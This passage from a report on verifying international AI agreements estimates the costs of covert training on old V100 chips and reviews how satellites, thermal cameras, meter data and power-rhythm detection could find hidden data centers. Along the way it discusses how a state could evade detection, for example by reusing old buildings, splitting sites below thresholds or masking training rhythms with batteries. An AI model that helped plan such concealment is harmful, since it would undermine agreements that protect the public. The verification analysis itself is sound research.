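| GB200 | $176–237 million | $66 million | $4 million | $16 million |

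The hardware prices start from Epoch AI's estimates of $25,000 for an H100 and $2.6 to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack. The H100 price used here also includes servers and a network, and the GB200 price also includes a network between the racks.

If the state has to construct a building, using V100s it already owns would cost more than buying GB200s. The V100 building costs about $430 million more than the GB200 building, and that difference exceeds the price of the GB200s. Over three years, with electricity at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the V100 facility would cost about $580 million, the A100 facility about $300 million, and the GB200 facility $250 to $310 million. The V100s would be cheaper only if smugglers charged more than about twice the normal price for GB200s.

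The result reverses for a state that already has a building with 56 megawatts of power and cooling, such as a disused factory or an old supercomputing center. It would pay little beyond the $28 million a year for electricity and would avoid the cost of the V100 building in the table, which equals 18 years of that electricity. A longer run also saves on construction, since the building for the 10^25 FLOP job on DGX-2s would cost about $165 million for a 100-day run but about $45 million for a year-long one.

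Poor cooling would add relatively little to the running costs. If the PUE rose from 1.14 to 1.43, the DGX-2s would need another 14 megawatts, or about $7 million a year at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A state without old chips could probably buy them cheaply. The Next Platform puts the launch price of both the V100 and the A100 at around $10,000. A100s and H100s lost about half their value in two years, which matches Epoch AI's assumption that prices fall by 30% a year. If that rate held until late 2026, a V100 would cost about $350 and an A100 about $1,000, so enough of either chip would cost around $30 million, excluding servers. Nobody has good evidence that prices keep falling at that rate for nine years, and a buyer looking for 79,000 V100s at once would push prices up.

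### Chinese subsidies for less efficient chips

China already subsidizes electricity so that its companies can use less efficient chips. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the power bills of some large data centers by up to half. China Economic Review's *China offers tech giants cheap power* reports the discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and says data centers had to use domestic chips to qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and says additional cash incentives could cover about a year of a data center's running costs.

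These accounts all rely on the same Financial Times report, which cites unnamed sources, but the policy fits what Beijing has done openly. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) notes that the government had banned certain Nvidia chips and barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centers, although the domestic chips used more electricity. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) explains that Huawei cannot match Nvidia chip for chip, so it links more chips into larger systems, and cheap power makes the extra consumption tolerable. A state that built a cluster of V100s would also be using more chips and more electricity to make up for weaker hardware.

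It is harder to establish how much extra power China accepts by using domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the switch raised power use by 30% to 50% compared with Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced performance made for the Chinese market. That figure probably describes running finished models for users, which depends heavily on memory speed. It does not measure a penalty in training, because Epoch AI's data gives both Ascend chips more than twice the H20's rated computation per watt.

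Horinger is more useful for this comparison. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, H100s would need about 103 megawatts to match it, so Huawei is using some 67 megawatts more than it would with H100s. The V100 facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would use 37 megawatts more than H100s and 43 more than GB200s. One Chinese site therefore already uses more extra power than the V100 facility would, although it draws only about 1.6 times as much power as H100s would, compared with 3.9 times for the V100 facility.

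The subsidies could also exceed the V100 facility's power bill. If Horinger ran at full load with a PUE of 1.25 and a 50% discount cut its electricity price to 0.4 yuan per kWh, the discount would be worth about $100 million a year, compared with $28 million for the V100 facility's electricity.

Some of this electricity costs the state very little. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a source of demand for surplus wind and solar power. The largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, in the region where grid operators most often have to turn this power away. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, and the V100 facility would need less than 0.02% of that.

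China's electricity subsidies suggest that a power bill of tens of millions of dollars would be unlikely to deter a large state from breaking an agreement. A poorer state with expensive power and no suitable building would have more reason to hesitate. The subsidies are not evidence that China would break an agreement, since they support a public industrial policy that brings in customers and tax revenue. The cost also mattered to the companies that had to pay it, which complained to regulators about their higher bills. Caixin Global reports that Inner Mongolia withdrew an earlier round of electricity subsidies in 2022, and local governments may do so again.

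### Which assumption matters most

The V100 estimates depend on four technical assumptions. The table varies them one at a time for the 10^25 FLOP job on DGX-2 servers. The GB200 run stays the same except in the row on number format.

| Change | V100 energy, with cooling | V100 energy ÷ GB200 energy |
|---|---|---|
| None (35% utilization, 16-bit, overhead 2.08, PUE 1.14) | 45 GWh | 7.5 |
| V100 utilization of 20%, as for GPT-3 | 79 GWh | 13 |
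| V100 utilization of 40% | 40 GWh | 6.6 |
| GB200 run in 8-bit | 45 GWh | 15 |
| V100 overhead of 1.82, Epoch AI's multiplier | 40 GWh | 6.6 |
| V100 overhead of 1.46, as in the DGX-1 | 32 GWh | 5.3 |
| V100 overhead of 1.10, as measured for GPT-3 | 24 GWh | 4.0 |
| V100 PUE of 1.43 | 57 GWh | 9.4 |

Utilization has the largest effect on the V100 run. Raising it from 20% to 40% halves the run's energy use, and a program's engineers could achieve almost any rate in that range, depending on their skill and the model. Server overhead has nearly as large an effect. The number format has the largest effect on the ratio but does not affect the V100 facility.

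Utilization and overhead also tend to rise and fall together, because chips draw less power while they wait for data. Using GPT-3's values for both gives about 42 gigawatt-hours, close to the original 45. The extremes in the table are therefore less likely than they look, and an estimate that combined the lowest utilization with full rated power would be too high.

For a facility of fixed size, utilization changes the length of the job much more than the power. At 20% utilization, the 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 58 days to finish instead of 33. The operator's schedule affects power more than any of the four assumptions does. Stretching the job from 100 days to a year cuts the V100 facility's power from 18.8 megawatts to 5.2.

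## Tests of finding data centers from satellites and aircraft

Outside observers have trouble spotting data centers that draw less than 10 megawatts. A V100 facility that draws 18.8 megawatts is above that limit, and one that draws 5.2 is below it. The limit comes mainly from one small test of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Most other successes with satellite images involve sites that somebody had already announced or reported.

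A country can photograph another by satellite without its permission, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists remote sensing among the methods a nation can use on its own. Aircraft take sharper pictures and can photograph a building from the side, but as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a state can refuse to let them fly over.

### What the images show

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they show the outside of a building but not the chips inside. The most useful clues are the power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The building's size and flat, pale roof are weak evidence, because many warehouses have both. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according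 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst.

Cooling towers look like rectangular blocks with a row of large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are boxes the shape of shipping containers, with many small fans. Backup generators are similar boxes without fans. A substation is usually a gray lot with metal frames and transformers.

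The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images with pixels 10 meters wide, which show cleared land and new buildings but not fans. The Federation's guide calls for pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify equipment, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters for counting fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, photographing an area the size of China once would cost about $140 million, and clouds would hide some of the land. A government with its own satellites would not pay these prices, but people or software would still have to examine the images.

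Any of the three clues can be missing. Operators in China often put substations inside buildings, and some in the United Arab Emirates do the same because of the heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as newer chips increase the power used in each building, but a sparsely filled room of V100s would not have that problem.

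### Clymer's image classifier

The researcher Joshua Clymer published the classifier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use it as their main evidence that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts. The classifier missed four sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The true detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap, or above 10 megawatts if the large sites in the sample were much larger than that. A 5.2-megawatt V100 facility would fall in the range where the classifier wasn't tested.

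Four misses are also weak evidence that the classifier always fails on small sites. If it could find half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score on larger sites is likewise weak evidence that it always finds them, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were tested. With 20 larger sites, for example, a classifier that missed one in ten would have a 12% chance of finding them all.

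They do not report a false-alarm rate either, which matters as much in a search as the misses. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to be worth checking, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Investigators would have 1,000 false leads, perhaps to find a single hidden site. Even a perfect data center classifier would not show which data centers are illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which presumably do ordinary commercial work.

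The sample is also biased, as it would be in any such test, because a tester can only count a miss at a data center already known to exist. Sites that their owners had hidden well would be absent, and the classifier would probably do worse on them.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public. Their limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. They do not rule out that a state could hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think this would be difficult at the upper end. A Federation of American Scientists report that appeared after Clymer's classifier still describes automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual.

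### Cooling equipment at different sizes

The stronger argument for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that facilities of three sizes would need with the equipment on ordinary American buildings. They assume 1,000 H100s use about 1 megawatt, slightly less than the servers' rated power.

| Facility | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears in the United States |
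|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, about 10,000 H100s | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers of any kind: 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1 MW, about 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Central chillers: 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of the floor space |
| 100 kW, about 100 H100s | Two to six indoor cooling units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of commercial buildings, with 58% of the floor space |

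Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt facility could fit into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard a group of cooling towers beside such a building as an anomaly worth investigating. A 1-megawatt facility's chillers would look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-meter container, and its condensers look like ordinary air conditioning.

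The anomaly at 10 megawatts is less clear than the percentages suggest. The United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, and about 175,000 of the smaller ones, or 3%, have some kind of cooling tower. Most of these towers are small rooftop units, which an analyst could probably tell from a tall array on the ground. But the 18,500 square meters in the American survey is floor area on all storeys. A ten-storey hotel could exceed that while covering only 2,000 square meters of land. From directly above, it would look like a small building with a cooling tower, though its shadow would show its height.

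An operator could also avoid cooling towers by using air-cooled chillers. The Stargate site in Abilene, which has more than 800 megawatts of computing equipment, uses them. The chillers that Koopmanschap and Barten describe each remove roughly a megawatt of heat, so a 10-megawatt facility would need about ten. A row of ten would stand out beside a small warehouse, but much less at a large hospital or factory.

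Even with cooling towers, there might be little to see. Epoch AI examined a Google building in Omaha with seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated that the towers could remove 210 megawatts of heat, or 15 megawatts per fan. A 10-megawatt facility would need only one fan of that size, though it would more likely have several smaller ones.

These comparisons compare heat, so they apply equally to old and new chips. They make a sudden change at exactly 10 megawatts unlikely. The equipment gradually becomes less unusual from about 10 megawatts down to 1, and how much it stands out depends on the neighborhood.

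### Power and floor area as clues

Once an analyst has identified the cooling equipment, its size gives an estimate of a site's power. Epoch AI does this with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The number and diameter of the fans, together with the floor space of each unit, give the capacity per unit:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

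The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The power of the whole facility is the IT power multiplied by the PUE at peak load, which is usually 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

For the Google building, the estimate almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. At other sites with reference values, Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so errors on new sites would be larger. The product specifications allow an error of up to a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it put at 10 megawatts would probably have between 7 and 14.

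The model estimates how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, since an image does not show how fast the fans are turning. Epoch AI says the average power use of the sites in its catalog is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity.

A larger risk is mistaking one kind of equipment for another. Epoch AI's cooling-tower formula gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The analysts rejected this as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

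Floor area helped there to limit what was plausible, but it is a poor way to estimate power. The Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square meters. That is 1 kilowatt per square meter, compared with 4.1 kilowatts per square meter in the main building at Colossus 1. If that footprint is the building's, an analyst who assumed the density of Colossus 1 would overestimate Ajman's power by a factor of about four, and a warehouse of the same size might use almost no power.

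A building can help an investigator decide where to look, but its cooling and electrical equipment show whether it is likely to hold computers. A big shed with a small substation and no visible cooling equipment gives an investigator little reason to suspect a data center, unless the operator has hidden the equipment indoors.

### Known sites and unknown sites

The largest public test of what open searches can achieve is Epoch AI's catalog, which in late 2026 listed 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of 157 megawatts each. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the catalog covered 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide as of November 2025. By December 3, 2026, that share had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

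This is good progress for a year of work from mostly public material, but the 46% doesn't measure how likely a data center is to be detected. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, and many of the others may be easy to find once someone looks. It acknowledges that it misses sites that no news story or database mentions, and that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. It also leaves out, with some exceptions, data centers that opened before 2024, so its search excludes most halls built for V100s and A100s, however visible they may be.

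Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, news story, social media post or existing database, and then uses satellite images to find the exact address. For example, its analysts knew from reports that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for recently cleared land, found several candidate buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

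The analysts found new Amazon and Microsoft data centers by chance while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of a Meta data center. But that area has a cluster of them, and a covert program could choose a place where nobody expects a data center.

The Federation of American Scientists examined two sites whose locations it knew. At the first, in Ajman, an image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows storage units and two fenced construction yards. An analyst who saw only that image would have had no reason to suspect a data center. By October 14, the day before the announcement, even a free Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground.

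After that, images were better evidence of progress than the company's statements. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearly complete in August. According to the Federation's report, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

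Analysts would have no press releases to check for a covert data center, but its construction would leave traces over months that a finished building does not. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may also show how many rows of racks the builder plans, which an analyst could use to estimate capacity. An operator who moved V100s into an old factory or computing center would avoid most of this exposure.

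The second site was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Estimates of its power based on cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Comparing substations gave a closer estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation, and the images showed another of similar size. The analyst inferred that the second could also supply about 150 megawatts, which agreed with the utility's announcement. This inference depended on the published capacity of the first substation.

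Colossus also provides the clearest case of aerial photography exposing a breach of the rules. The Federation's report says that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but that photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. An environmental group had commissioned the flight to inspect the site. After public complaints, xAI began to remove turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Here too, everyone already knew where the site was, but the case shows that a program that generates its own power to stay out of [grid records](#) may add large, recognizable machines to its site.

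The Federation's report concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Smaller ones may occupy part of an existing building, and even some of the largest may look too generic to identify without a prior lead. This does not quite contradict Clymer's result, because a classifier that can recognize a data center in a picture someone has chosen may not be able to find one among pictures of everything else.

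### Heat in infrared

Thermal cameras can provide evidence that equipment is running, which ordinary images lack. They measure infrared radiation from warm surfaces, and they work at night. They seem well suited to finding data centers, since a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat.

The British company SatVu sells the sharpest thermal images commercially available from orbit, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image* (SatVu, 2025) includes a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which warm chillers and transformers show which parts of the site are active. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can detect when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it.

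These are a vendor's claims, and some need correcting. SatVu said the Rockdale picture showed "near-real-time activity" when it published the picture in December 2025, but the picture was about two years old. It came from HotSat-1, which worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. Payload, a space industry news outlet, reported that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it published the picture.

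The site was also an easy target. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, identifies the probable location as a well-known mine that uses 700 megawatts, 70 times the 10-megawatt limit. SatVu's claim that its monitoring works in any weather is doubtful too, because thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation these cameras measure.

SatVu again has a working satellite, HotSat-2, which began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The satellite's first published images show two refineries and a gas plant. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), it photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. This supports the company's claim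 that it can detect a change of activity early, though only at a site whose location was already public.

Searching for an unknown site would be much harder. One SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so covering a country the size of China would take about 600,000 images. A 12-meter container would be three to four pixels long and less than one pixel wide. Many ordinary things are also warm, such as factories, bakeries and dark roofs in the sun. Taking images at night would avoid most of the heat from sunlight but not the heat from industry.

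A site's heat output is also hard to infer from a thermal image, because evaporation keeps a cooling tower's surfaces fairly cool and an air-cooled chiller blows most of its heat away in the air. An analyst might therefore see that a site is active but be unable to calculate its power.

Independent tests on data centers have barely begun. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector*, a University of Wisconsin poster (Friedland and Holloway, 2025), lists the heat signatures of data centers as future work, and the Federation's report also leaves thermal images to later research. The closest independent test concerned nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment in which analysts combined thermal images with ordinary ones and public information to confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor, whose location they already knew, was probably running again.

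## Electricity records and past cases of hidden power use

If a building that looks like an ordinary factory from above uses the public grid, the utility measures its load, the power it draws at each moment. Those records could show that the site uses far more power than its stated business needs. But many legal sites have loads that are just as large and vary over time in the same way, and a state that wanted to hide a program could probably control what its utilities disclosed.

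### The load of a computing site

A training run keeps its chips busy day and night, so its load is high and nearly flat, whereas an office uses most of its power during working hours. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a flat load as the pattern to look for. Older chips raise the load without changing its shape. Including cooling, hardware equivalent to 10,000 H100s would draw about 56 megawatts if it consisted of V100s and 7.5 megawatts if it consisted of GB200s.

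Many legal customers also have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten's examples at around 10 megawatts are data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. At 1 megawatt, the list also includes hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. A 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among the millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone.

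A covert program could also take over a site where people expect a large load. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes two cryptocurrency mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, that could each need up to 500 megawatts. A state that put V100s in a closed smelter might inherit both a grid connection and a plausible explanation for the load.

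Many cryptocurrency mines cut their power use when electricity prices rise or when a grid operator pays them to. A training run that paused as often would take longer, so a computing load that never responds to prices is slightly more suspicious.

### Who can read the meters

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. This is a serious limit when the suspect is a state, which can order a utility to withhold or alter its records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers obtaining grid data through espionage instead, or using devices that measure activity on the grid. It warns that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

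National totals are easier to obtain but much less useful. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to check whether the growth figures were exaggerated. But a covert program would add very little to China's total. The 56-megawatt V100 facility would use about 2.5% of the electricity in a country that generates 20 terawatt-hours a year. EIA estimated that known cryptocurrency mines running at full capacity would use a similar share of average American demand, 2.3%. Mining on that scale worried grid planners.

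A program could also avoid the public grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions putting a data center inside a power plant, and one cryptocurrency mine in Pennsylvania already gets its electricity directly from the nuclear plant next door.

EIA also collects generation data from nearly every American power plant. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, combined output rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. EIA identified these five from news articles and company reports that linked them to mining, then used its records to confirm the change.

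Even with an accurate reading of a site's power use, an inspector can't determine its computing capacity without knowing which chips it uses. At 35% utilization, 10 megawatts of IT power for a year would provide about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP on DGX-2 servers, which use V100s, and 1.7 × 10^26 on GB200 racks. An inspector who assumed that a V100 site used GB200s would overestimate its computation by a factor of 7.5.

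### How many sites have similar loads

In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, the range Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals. For the largest sites, they added up the data centers that big technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's global power use. They expect they missed many sites, especially in China and among smaller data centers that companies run for themselves.

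Pilz and Heim's central estimates are about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts and 400 between 10 and 100. The table uses these figures to give a rough estimate of how many data centers are at least as large as a covert facility for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. It assumes 20,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts and a steady decline in numbers between the sizes that Pilz and Heim estimated.

| Covert facility | Total power | Data centers worldwide at least as large |
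|---|---|---|
| GB200, one-year run | 0.7 MW | about 4,300 |
| V100, one-year run | 5.2 MW | about 900 |
| GB200, 33-day run | 7.5 MW | about 700 |
| V100, 33-day run | 56 MW | about 200 |

A program using V100s would therefore have a fifth to a third as many data centers to hide among as one using GB200s, although it would draw 7.5 times as much power. The counts are from 2023, and the number of large sites has grown since then.

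Newer counts cover only the United States. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study estimating that 403 American data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 23 megawatts each. In November 2026, EIA proposed an annual survey of every American data center with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity. It expects about 1,400 responses, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Pilz and Heim estimated that the United States has a third of the world's data centers. If so, and if each response covers one site, about 4,200 data centers worldwide have at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, compared with about 3,300 from the trend behind the table.

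Cryptocurrency mines add to the number of similar loads. By early 2024, EIA had identified 137 mines in the United States. It knew the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts and averaged about 102 megawatts each. It knew both the location and the capacity of only 52.

EIA found these mines through trade publications, company accounts, news articles, web searches and letters that mining companies had sent to members of Congress, not by looking for large loads. It explained that mines are hard to identify among millions of electricity customers and often move in search of cheaper power. EIA also used a model of worldwide Bitcoin mining to estimate American consumption at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year. The difference between those two figures is about 130 times what the 56-megawatt V100 facility would use in a year.

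Efforts to collect better data have moved slowly. EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024 but halted it after two companies sued, Kearney of Reuters reported. In March 2026, it started voluntary pilot surveys in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers (EIA, 2026). National estimates still rely on models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates electricity use from equipment shipments and the estimated consumption of each device. Utilities meter their own customers, but EIA says no source comprehensively measures how much electricity data centers use.

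New American rules may draw more attention to the largest loads. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that proposed grid standards would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines. If another country had the same rules, the 56-megawatt V100 facility would be just above the threshold and the equivalent GB200 facility would be far below it. EIA's proposed 1-megawatt threshold would cover the year-long run on V100s but not the one on GB200s. A covert program would not report itself, and it could stay under the 50-megawatt threshold by splitting the V100s between two sites.

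### An example of a search

Suppose investigators have reliable meter data for a country with 1,000 legal sites that draw a flat load above 10 megawatts. This number is plausible for a country the size of the United States, where the 403 data centers and 137 mines total 540 sites before counting factories, though some are probably smaller than 10 megawatts. The investigators think there is a 50% chance that the country also has one hidden AI facility.

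At the start, each flat load has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the hidden facility. The investigators then compare each site's load with its permits, its stated business and satellite images. Suppose this check would flag a hidden facility 90% of the time and an innocent site 5% of the time:

1,000 innocent sites × 5% = 50 false leads

50% chance of a hidden facility × 90% = 0.45 expected true leads

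0.45 ÷ 50.45 = 0.9% chance that a flagged site is the hidden facility

If one team needs a week to inspect a site, it would take about a year to clear the 50 false leads, compared with 19 years to inspect all 1,000 sites. If every flagged site turned out to be innocent, the chance that a hidden facility existed would fall from 50% to 9%. Some chance would remain because the first check could have missed the facility.

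Investigators who knew that the program used V100s could start with larger loads. If the other sites followed the same size trend as data centers, a cutoff of 50 megawatts would reduce the 1,000 sites to about 390 and the false leads to about 20. But the program could stay below the cutoff by training for longer, and the investigators' list would then not include its site.

### Detecting the rhythm of training

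A specialized meter could help to distinguish training from other computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a rhythm in a facility's power draw. In each training step, which takes about a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. The length of a step drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them. It raised a false alarm for 1% of recordings in which the site was mainly running finished models for users.

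Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of calculation in each step by a large factor, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment on one A100, the disguise required 93% more computation to train a model to the same standard. If that held for a large run on V100s, the electricity for 10^25 FLOP would rise from 45 to 87 gigawatt-hours.

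The method should work on V100s and A100s because it needs no special hardware inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that inspectors would struggle to identify a chip's work from its power use, and the new results are encouraging on that point. But all the facility data was simulated, and an operator could hide the rhythm in power use by putting batteries between the chips and the meter. Some legal computing has a similar rhythm and could cause false alarms.

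The meter must also take at least two readings a second. Utilities usually store one every 15 minutes to an hour, so existing electricity records would not show the rhythm. Investigators would have to install a suitable meter, so they would already need to know about the site.

### Bitcoin mining in China and Malaysia

Bitcoin miners run specialized chips continuously to compete for new coins. In 2021, China banned all cryptocurrency transactions and many miners left the country, but some reportedly continued illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China still had 21% of the world's Bitcoin mining in December 2021, compared with 38% for the United States and 13% for Kazakhstan.

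Cambridge's central estimate for Bitcoin mining worldwide in 2023 was 120 terawatt-hours. A 21% share would be 25 terawatt-hours, an average load of 2.9 gigawatts, or about as much as 50 of the 56-megawatt V100 facilities. Cambridge's range of 67 to 240 terawatt-hours would give 1.6 to 5.8 gigawatts. The Chinese government had far more access to its own grid than foreign inspectors would have, yet mining on this scale apparently continued for months after the ban.

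More recent figures are a poor measure of how much mining remains in China. In a 2024 survey, companies based in the United States accounted for 75.4% of the power consumption that miners reported. China was not among the top five countries, and Kazakhstan was fifth with 2.6%, so China's share of the reported consumption was at most 2.6%. But the survey covered only about 48% of the network's computing power, and illegal miners have good reason not to answer.

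Outsiders could estimate how much mining continued because Bitcoin produces data that a covert AI program would not. Anyone can calculate the network's total computing power from public data on the difficulty of its puzzles and the rate at which miners solve them. Mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, also have information on where their members connect from, although members can disguise this.

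In other ways, miners are easier to hide than an AI program. Each mining machine can work almost independently, so miners can scatter their machines over many small sites. EIA notes that miners often stack the machines in containers, which are quick to move. A large training run works best at one large site. Local officials in China may also have tolerated some of the mining, so the case does not show what a determined search would find.

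Utilities can find miners more easily when the miners steal electricity. Illegal miners in Malaysia have bypassed the meters at thousands of premises. A utility can detect this kind of theft by comparing the electricity it sends into a neighborhood with the amount the meters there record, then sending inspectors where the two differ. This comparison helps expose even sites that use far less than 10 megawatts, but it would not reveal a state program that paid its bills, because the meters would record the electricity it used.

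### Uranium enrichment

Nuclear weapons programs went through the opposite change, moving to machines that used far less power. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Early plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. This takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, need about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit.

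Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. Spread over a year, that would require an average of 1.4 megawatts with gaseous diffusion or 29 kilowatts with centrifuges. Diffusion thus uses nearly 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges, while V100s use 7.5 times as much as GB200s for the same computation.

In practice, diffusion plants drew much more than 1.4 megawatts because they needed so many stages. The biggest American plants could each draw more than 1,000 megawatts, enough for their waste heat to show up in infrared satellite images. A small centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building and draw less power than many supermarkets.

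People, purchases and intelligence work exposed the best-known secret centrifuge programs. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009, the American, British and French governments revealed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had followed for years. In 2003, officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Public accounts do not give electricity use as the first clue in these cases.

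A V100 program would be much easier to detect by its power use than a small centrifuge plant, but harder than a large diffusion plant. Even the year-long V100 run, at 5.2 megawatts, would draw about 180 times as much power as centrifuges making one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The 56-megawatt facility would draw less than 6% as much as one of the largest diffusion plants. Confirming a suspicion would be harder than with uranium, because enrichment can leave particles that inspectors can collect and analyze, while an illegal training run can use the same equipment as a legal data center.

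Chip purchases may reveal less about a V100 program than parts purchases revealed about centrifuges. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists older chips as a way to evade customs checks, and a state may already own its V100s. But without a suitable building, the state would need transformers and cooling equipment for 56 megawatts instead of 7.5, and contractors to install them. Investigators might learn of those orders before the facility drew any power.

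## Models of covert programs and the effect of a larger footprint

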